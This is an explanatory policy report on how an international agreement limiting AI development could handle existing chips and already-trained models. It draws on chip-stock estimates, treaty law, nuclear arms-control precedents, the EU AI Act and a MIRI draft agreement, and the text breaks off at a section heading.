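# Existing AI chips and already-trained models when an AI agreement enters into force

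## Chips and models an agreement would inherit

An international agreement to limit AI development might cap the size of the models its parties train, or forbid them to run large numbers of AI chips outside inspected facilities. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, so the possible terms come from drafts and proposals. Whatever its terms, an agreement would take effect when the world already has tens of millions of AI chips and many trained models, including capable ones that anyone can download. Its drafters would have to decide what happens to these existing chips and models.

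A limit on future training leaves existing chips and models in place. A party can still use chips it bought before the agreement for a forbidden training run, and if it withdraws, it can start one quickly. Models trained before the agreement work just as well after it. But people also rely on these chips and models for everyday tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Switching off existing chips and models would take something away from those users immediately, whereas a rule about chips that nobody has built yet would affect them much less.

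### Chips, FLOP and weights

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are leading examples. In debates about AI agreements, "legacy chips" means accelerators that are already deployed, though the semiconductor industry uses the phrase for the older-generation chips that go into cars and appliances.

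AI chips vary a lot in computing power, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

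H100-equivalents measure chips by their specifications on paper. They leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter for running models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compared this kind of measure with an index that includes both. Computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. A cap written in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of that growth.

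A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, and the total number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of a training run's size. For a standard language model there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data)

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the trained model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments). Those figures imply roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

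An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a thousand H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and ten thousand perform 10^25 in the same time.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it to get answers or actions, which is called inference. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Post-training is further training after the first large run, for instance to make the model follow instructions or work through long problems, and it also changes the weights. The same chips can do both training and inference, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. It would therefore be hard to identify which chips a rule aimed at "training chips" covers.

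### How many chips, and whose

In January 2026 Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May there was a later figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, with the stock having tripled during that year. (The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, which is a coincidence: some chips are much weaker than an H100 and others much stronger.)

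Some AI chips that have been sold are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. When an agreement enters into force, many chips would therefore still be in crates or on their way to a data centre, and a declaration that covered only running machines would omit millions of H100-equivalents.

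A stock somewhere above 40 million H100-equivalents seems a fair guess for late 2026, based on two rough calculations. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 very large data centres, either running or under construction in July, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. That implies a total of about 44 million, though the figure is shaky because some of the sites were unfinished. Applying Li's growth of 2.6 times in a year to the 16 million sold by the third quarter of 2025 gives about 42 million. Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

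Any estimate of the existing stock of AI chips will soon be out of date. At 2.6-fold growth a year, chips sold in the past twelve months make up more than 60% of the stock's computing capacity. If growth continued at that pace and negotiators took two years, about 85% of the capacity their agreement inherited would come from chips that have not yet been sold. Retirements barely change these shares, because AI chips generally last several years and most are new.

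Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Who owns a chip and where it sits are separate matters, and a treaty has to deal with both, because inspectors visit places. Here the customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* are more useful: since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An agreement between those two countries would thus cover around four-fifths of the world's stock. The remaining fifth or so is still large. On a stock of 40 million it would be about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than the leading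 AI developers were using between them at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

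These median estimates from Epoch AI add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the 16 million that may have been running at the time. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds, serving smaller developers and running open-weight models. So an agreement that idled most of the world's AI chips would affect far more than the handful of companies whose models prompted it.

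OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware in the table. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Often one company holds a frontier model and another holds the chips it runs on, so a government carrying out the agreement would have to give orders to both.

### How many models

Two training-compute thresholds come up often. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A draft agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators knows how many existing models exceed each threshold.

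Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the true number must be much higher by now. The number above 10^24 FLOP would be higher still. But the public record on the most advanced models has been getting worse. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the models in *Our World in Data*'s chart of training computation have no estimate. The missing estimates are mostly for frontier models, including almost every leading model of the past year. Existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30.

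xAI's training run for Grok 4 is the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if that estimate were 30 times too high, the run would still have passed 10^25 FLOP. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading models of 2026 are very likely above both thresholds. Companies already know their own FLOP totals, so they could easily meet a duty to declare them, but outsiders would find the declarations hard to check.

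It's also unclear what should count as one model. A single large training run produces intermediate versions as well as a final one. The developer then post-trains the final version into several products and may use it to train smaller models. Each of these is a separate file of weights, so a treaty that required parties to list their models would need to specify whether to list them separately or as one entry.

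For an agreement, the most important distinction is who has the weights.

Some released models are closed, meaning that customers use them through an app or a programming interface and never receive the model file. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large cloud companies also host such interfaces. A closed model can therefore run in data centres that its developer doesn't control.

Other models are open-weight, and their weights are on an unknown number of machines. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3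 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. If an agreement entered into force tomorrow, abilities of this sort would already be in general circulation.

Developers also have internal models, which they have trained but never released. These include models awaiting release, research prototypes and models the developer considers too expensive or too dangerous to sell. No one knows how many exist. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Such work presumably leaves many trained models that no outsider has heard of.

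### Objects and files

A chip is an object with a manufacturer, a buyer and a location, and an owner who ships it to another country no longer has it. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The chips in the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would together draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, and the buildings around them roughly double that. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chips also wear out, so if production stopped, the stock would eventually shrink without anyone destroying chips.

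Model weights are easier to copy and hide than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The copy works exactly as well, has no serial number and never wears out. An inspector can watch a company delete a file and still not know whether another copy exists.

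Models can't run without chips, so an agreement could try to control models by controlling chips. This works much better for training than for inference. Training a model at 10^25 FLOP takes about ten thousand H100s for a month. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them, which would cost about $440,000 at the H100's release price of $34,000 each. A monitoring system that reliably finds clusters of a thousand chips would catch the training run but miss the 13 chips. Chip controls can still limit how widely a closed model is used, because serving millions of customers takes a large cluster, but they can't do much to stop a small group from running a model it already has.

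### What a treaty reaches by default

Under Article 28 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts or facts that took place, or situations that ceased to exist, before the treaty entered into force for that party, unless the parties agree otherwise. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. However, the rule is older than the Convention. In the 1952 Ambatielos case, the International Court of Justice refused to apply a 1926 treaty between Britain and Greece to events of 1922 and 1923.

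A training run that ended in 2025 doesn't breach a later agreement that forbids parties to train models above 10^25 FLOP, unless the agreement also covers past runs.

An AI agreement can apply to model weights from a training run that ended before it entered into force, because someone still has them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, explained in its commentary that a treaty applies to a situation that began earlier and continues after entry into force. For example, a Belgian court convicted the journalist Raymond De Becker of wartime collaboration and barred him for life from publishing, before Belgium joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1955. The European Commission of Human Rights could not review the conviction, but in 1958 it agreed to examine the ban because De Becker was still living under it. Possessing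 weights and keeping or operating chips are continuing situations like the ban, while the finished training run and the chip purchase are past events like the conviction.

An agreement can lawfully regulate existing chips and models, but its text has to do so explicitly. A ban on "training" would still let parties keep, copy and run every existing model unless the text also restricted those activities. Post-training an existing model after entry into force is a new act, so the ban could cover it if it defined training broadly enough. If a training run is half finished when the agreement enters into force, the agreement can stop the rest of it, but whether the FLOP already used count towards the ceiling depends on how the text defines a run. Because the agreement binds each state only from the date it enters into force for that state, a state that joined three years late would have three more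 years of completed runs that the agreement didn't cover, unless the agreement set one cut-off date for everyone.

### The courses open to negotiators

Governments have held a series of AI summits since the one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. None of these caps the size of training runs or requires states to declare their chips and models. An agreement that did so would need to include at least the United States and China, given where the chips are.

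An agreement could leave existing chips and models lawful and restrict only those that come later. This is called grandfathering, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something close to it for the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. An agreement could instead let parties keep their existing chips and models on condition that they declare them and accept monitoring. Or it could require parties to destroy them or retire them in stages, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with stockpiles of poison gas. Negotiators could choose different options for chips and for models.

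## Leaving existing holdings lawful

An AI agreement could grandfather existing holdings by exempting from its limits every chip that left the factory before a cut-off date and every model that had finished training by then. The parties would keep these chips and models without declaring them.

An agreement can exempt ownership of something without exempting every use of it. For example, it could let parties keep their existing chips but forbid them to use those chips for large training runs. Exempting the chips from monitoring as well would weaken the limit on training, because the other parties would have to take compliance on trust.

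### The case for an exemption

Any agreement needs the consent of the states that already have the chips, above all the United States and China. The hardware is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and requiring states to give it up at the outset would place the largest burden on the two governments that could most easily make the agreement fail by staying out. Under a limit on future chips and models, they would give up much less when they signed.

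Nuclear treaties suggest that states may be more willing to join an agreement that lets them keep what they already have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and all five joined, although France and China waited until 1992. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted for in 2017, requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons by a deadline, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The comparison is rough, because those nine states boycotted the 2017 negotiations and a lot had changed in the fifty years between the treaties.

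A rule about new chips is also easier to check, because inspectors could count the chips as they left a small number of factories. Counting existing chips would mean searching data centres and warehouses in dozens of countries, and nuclear inspectors have found it hard to be sure that a first inventory is complete. If existing chips are exempt, the agreement can start without an inventory of them.

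The exemption creates a verification problem, because when inspectors find a cluster they didn't know about, its owner can claim that the chips predate the agreement. Serial numbers and factory records should usually show whether they do. Models are harder to date, because a developer could train one after the cut-off date and claim to have finished it before. Each party could guard against this by depositing a cryptographic hash of every existing model. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can recompute, but it reveals nothing useful about the weights. But depositing hashes would tell the other parties roughly how many models a party has, so the exemption would no longer be entirely free of declarations.

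An exemption also keeps existing AI services running, so governments don't have to argue about which ones to cut while trying to get the agreement through their legislatures.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent from outside arms control. It limited the production and trade of CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, but let people keep the fridges and air conditioners that already contained them. Every UN member state has joined, and legal production of CFCs for most uses has ended, although old equipment went on leaking them for decades. Exempt AI chips pose a risk that old fridges did not, because their owners can put them to more harmful uses.

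### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cutoff, so no state could qualify by rushing a test.

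Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars every party except the five nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It doesn't require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own material. These five states later signed voluntary agreements that let the agency inspect some civilian facilities, but the NPT has never required them to declare their warheads.

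The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted five states rather than just the weapons they had in 1967, so they remained free to build more weapons and replace old ones with better ones. An AI agreement that similarly exempted certain countries or a list of existing developers would leave the leading players without any limit. An exemption for individual chips and model files would be much tighter, because it would not cover chips made after the cut-off date.

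Non-nuclear states saw the problem at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward treaty drafts in August 1967 that had no article on disarmament, and Mexico's delegation, under Jorge Castañeda, proposed amendments the following month. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of documents on the negotiations, Burr (2018) traces the disarmament article to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

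In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline for finishing the negotiations and no target number of warheads. The "liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" appears only in the preamble, as something that the easing of international tension should make possible. Because the duty falls on every party, a nuclear-weapon state can always point to another party that isn't ready to negotiate.

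Two procedural articles also made the arrangement hard to change. Article VIII requires the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states to any amendment, so any of them can veto the removal of the exemption they benefit from. Article X originally gave the other parties some leverage, since the treaty ran for only 25 years and a majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. To secure that decision, the nuclear-weapon states made political promises, including a test-ban treaty by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. After the extension, the other parties could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

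### What happened to the arsenals

The NPT has been very successful at getting states to join. By the UN's count, 191 states have joined, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb surely explain part of why the number is so low, but more than 180 states have also stayed in the treaty for decades despite its unequal terms.

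The cut-off date kept some states from joining with their weapons. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so neither can join as a nuclear-weapon state unless the parties amend the treaty. Without an amendment, they would have to disarm first, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. An AI agreement with a fixed date could face the same problem with any country that stayed out at first, built up its holdings and later wanted to join.

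The NPT has a much weaker record of shrinking the arsenals. The world had fewer than 40,000 warheads when the treaty entered into force in 1970. By 1986, after Article VI had been in force for sixteen years, the number had risen to about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running estimate.

By January 2026 the total had dropped to an estimated 12,187, 83% below the peak. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. Washington and Moscow made those cuts through bilateral treaties and unilateral steps, with little involvement from other NPT members. Article VI may have helped a little. The preamble to the 2010 New START treaty, for example, mentions the two countries' obligations under it. But Article VI had been in force since 1970,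 so the end of the Cold War fits the timing of the cuts far better.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but the number available for use is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, put about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outpace this dismantling. China went from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025. Britain had planned to come down to 180 but raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021.

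New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records no formal American answer before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The treaty had also required both sides to declare their deployed forces, so its expiry reduces what outsiders can know about them.

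In the spring of 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for the NPT's four-week eleventh review conference. It ended without an agreed final document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

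Article VI is only part of the explanation. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a regional issue: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. Without those disputes, the nuclear-weapon states might have agreed to another paragraph on disarmament, though it probably wouldn't have bound them to much. Still, Iran's complaint shows how the inequality can look to a state without nuclear weapons. Iran had accepted inspection of its nuclear material, and two nuclear-armed states had bombed the inspected sites.

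### The quarrel over existing fissile material

A second nuclear case is closer to the choice in an AI agreement, because the argument is explicitly about whether a limit on new production should also cover existing stocks. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear weapon, and making it is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. The natural place to negotiate the treaty was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus.

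The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon consulted members of the Conference on Disarmament about a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. They disagreed about whether the talks should also cover material that states had already produced. The Shannon mandate, set out in his report of March 1995, left the question open and allowed any delegation to raise it once the talks had begun.

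The United States has long held that a fissile material cut-off treaty should leave existing stocks unaffected, and its 2006 draft banned only future production. Such a treaty would restrict the United States very little, because it stopped making fissile material for weapons decades ago and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads in storage.

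Pakistan, by contrast, argues that a ban on production alone would freeze India's lead in fissile material, and it wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well. Its objection hardened after 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rules. The exemption let India import uranium for its power stations and, Pakistan says, keep more of its own for bombs.

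India has only slightly more warheads than Pakistan, about 190 to 170 according to Kristensen and colleagues. Pakistan's concern is the plutonium that India could turn into weapons later, including plutonium from power reactors outside international safeguards. Delay has also benefited Pakistan, which has kept producing its own fissile material. Whatever its motives, Pakistan's objection has been enough to hold up a treaty. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998. The Conference agreed on a new work programme in 2009, but Pakistan blocked its implementation, and there is still no treaty more than thirty years after the General Assembly's resolution.

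China would have some reason to take a position like Pakistan's in negotiations over an AI agreement. If the parties stopped adding chips but kept the ones they had, the United States would have roughly seven times as much computing capacity on its territory as China. Pakistan could block the talks because of a consensus rule, but China wouldn't need one, because an agreement without it would leave a leading AI developer not bound by its limits.

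Drafters could deal with this by capping each party's total computing capacity and counting old chips towards the cap. A party with few chips could then build up to the cap, while a party already above it could keep what it had but add nothing. China would find that much easier to accept. But the cap requires knowing how many old chips each side has, and avoiding that count is one of the main attractions of grandfathering.

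### The grace period in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act began to place duties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives them until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. Providers must write technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

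The exemption is temporary, and it lets existing services keep running throughout. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines further relaxed the requirements by not making providers retrain an old model where complying with the copyright rules for past training is impossible. A developer can't easily document data it collected years ago, and the Commission accepts an explanation instead.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act in many places but seems to have left this deadline alone. An independent online guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven amendments, and none of them alters Article 111(3). The same article does now contain a new grace period and a clearer version of an older one:

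| Provision | What it exempts | How the exemption ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 111(2) | High-risk AI systems on the market before the rules for them apply | When the provider significantly changes the design |
| Article 111(3) | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | On 2 August 2027 |
| Article 111(4), added in 2026 | Systems generating synthetic content, on the market before 2 August 2026, from the duty to mark their output | On 2 December 2026 |

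Under the clarification of Article 111(2), a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If an AI agreement similarly exempted the H100 by type, manufacturers could keep making H100s indefinitely. Tying the exemption to each chip's serial number would prevent that.

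The "significant change in design" test could be useful for models. A developer could keep an exempt model in service but would lose the exemption if it gave the model substantial further training. Without some such condition, a developer could use post-training to make a model it had trained before the cut-off date much more capable.

The AI Act is a limited precedent. Its duties mostly concern paperwork and risk management, and a provider can meet them by doing more work on a model it already has. If an agreement forbade models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, no further work could make an existing model above that threshold comply. A grace period would only delay when the owner had to shut it down.

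### Rules that apply only to new chips

Several American measures and proposals place requirements on AI chips when they are sold or exported, but not on chips already in place. Most aim to stop smuggling or slow China's progress, and none is a draft treaty, but they involve the same stock of older chips that an AI agreement would have to address.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped the computing capacity that companies could export to most countries. It counted exports from 2025 to 2027 towards the caps, but not chips those countries had already received. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate the same month, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export.

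These measures apply at export because the government can then refuse to license chips that lack the required feature. Once a chip is running in a data centre abroad, the government has to rely on the owner's cooperation or on the manufacturer's continuing support for the product.

Another reason is that hardware safeguards are hard to add to existing chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed secure hardware mechanisms that could help enforce rules on how people use AI chips. The owner of a finished chip can't add a new circuit to it. Tamper resistance also works best when the manufacturer can protect the device from the start, rather than after it has spent years with an owner who has an interest in defeating the protection.

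Requiring a feature only on new chips makes sense if it needs new circuits, but much less sense if a software update could add it to existing chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built an optional software service that can help to show which country a chip is in, partly by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers can install the service on chips they already have.

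Newer chips may also soon make up most of the world's computing capacity, which would make the exemption matter less each year. Relying on this may work for export controls, where each old chip that escapes the rule weakens it only slightly. It is riskier for an agreement that limits training, because the exempt chips include those in the largest clusters of the companies and states that the agreement is meant to restrain.

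### Inequality and a duty to reduce

If an agreement forbade new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but exempted existing models, xAI's Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would remain lawful. Its owner would keep a model trained with about 500 times as much computation as any newcomer could use. Better training methods might let newcomers catch up, but the agreement's parties would presumably try to restrict those too. Weights don't wear out, so the advantage could last as long as the agreement did. A country without a frontier developer might reasonably see little reason to sign.

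Open-weight models, which have no nuclear equivalent, reduce this inequality. If they stay lawful, anyone with enough chips can run a model a few months behind the closed frontier. Leaving existing models lawful is therefore less unfair to the have-nots than leaving existing warheads lawful was. However, it also keeps any dangerous abilities in those models available to everyone.

Defenders of grandfathering can answer the charge of permanent inequality by saying that the exemption is a starting point if the agreement also obliges holders to reduce what they have. Article VI of the NPT makes roughly this promise, so the treaty's record is the obvious place to test that answer.

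The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a poor record on disarmament. Warhead numbers rose steeply in its first sixteen years, then fell for reasons that had little to do with it. Usable stockpiles are growing again, and no treaty limits the two largest. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, which conflicts with the treaty's objective and spirit.

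Other states have tried to give the duty more force through the courts. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. It never ruled on whether the nuclear-armed states were negotiating in good faith.

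Still, Article VI is a weak test of what a duty to reduce could achieve, because it is mainly a duty to negotiate. More precise obligations have worked better. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles named the missiles, gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to eliminate them and let each side inspect the other. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline. Political conditions were unusually good, and both leaders wanted the reductions, so the treaty's precision only partly explains its success. But each side could see whether the other was on schedule, which nobody can do under Article VI.

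What happens to an exemption by default matters as much as how precise it is. The nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons when disarmament talks stall, so they lose nothing under the NPT by letting the talks stall for another decade. Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, the exemption runs out on 2 August 2027 if nobody acts. An AI agreement could likewise let its exemption for old chips or models lapse on a fixed date unless the parties voted to renew it. The holders would then have a reason to negotiate about what came next.

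A fixed date doesn't guarantee that an exemption will end on time either. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, partly because, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the technical standards weren't ready. The parties to an AI agreement could find similar reasons to extend an exemption, and the holders would probably be the first to ask. They could also threaten to leave the agreement. The NPT allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, a state about to lose its most capable models might well decide that the clause applied.

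## Declaring existing holdings and monitoring them

An agreement could let its parties keep and use their existing chips if they declare where the chips are and let inspectors check what they are used for. The most detailed text of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

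The United States and China would lead the coalition of parties, and each would have a veto on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's many numbers as their best guesses. Under the draft, parties must declare nearly all their AI chips but none of their existing models.

### Which chips a party must declare

Article V applies to any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to exceed the threshold. Each party must keep every such cluster in a facility it has declared to the Technical Body.

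Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and very few individuals own that many. The number comes from how long a cluster of that size would take to train something the draft forbids. Scher and colleagues assume that people train at 8-bit precision and use half of each chip's rated speed, which gives about 10^15 operations per second per H100:

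10^22 FLOP ÷ (16 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 6 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week

The draft lets anyone train up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission and bans training above 10^24. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week, but reaching the upper one would take two years, which is impractical. The Technical Body could lower the 16-H100 threshold, perhaps to eight, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 H100s will already be difficult to find.

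The threshold does much less to limit inference. A trillion-weight model can fit on 13 H100s, which is below the threshold, so a small company could run such a model on chips it never had to declare.

The definition might also catch some people by accident, because it can include hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be repurposed for it. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An esports arena with 54 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would presumably have to exempt such venues.

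### The register

Each party has 120 days from entry into force to locate its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it then updates at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The links matter because, with the training methods of 2025, chips joined by slow cables can run models but can't do large training runs.

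Such a register looks feasible, though 120 days is tight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible but allows up to a year to set one up. It also suggests a separate registry for data centres that draw more than a megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. MIRI's draft covers clusters down to about a sixtieth of that size.

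Several rules in Article V stop a party from shrinking what it has to declare:

- It may not split a large cluster into sets of 16 to avoid the duty. It can leave genuinely small sets where they are, but may not network them or rotate them between sites.
- It must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips, even within its own borders, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors can watch the transfer. Article VI presumes approval for sales between parties and refusal for sales to anyone outside the agreement.
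- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. Nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

Without the rule on broken chips, a party could write off 10,000 chips as faulty and repair them somewhere else. But read literally, the rule on transfers would seem to apply to a technician who returns one faulty chip to the manufacturer. A workable annex would need a faster procedure for routine repairs.

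The initial declaration is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for undeclared chips only when the agreement begins. The writers expect the parties to declare most existing capacity themselves.

### Who keeps the chips, and where

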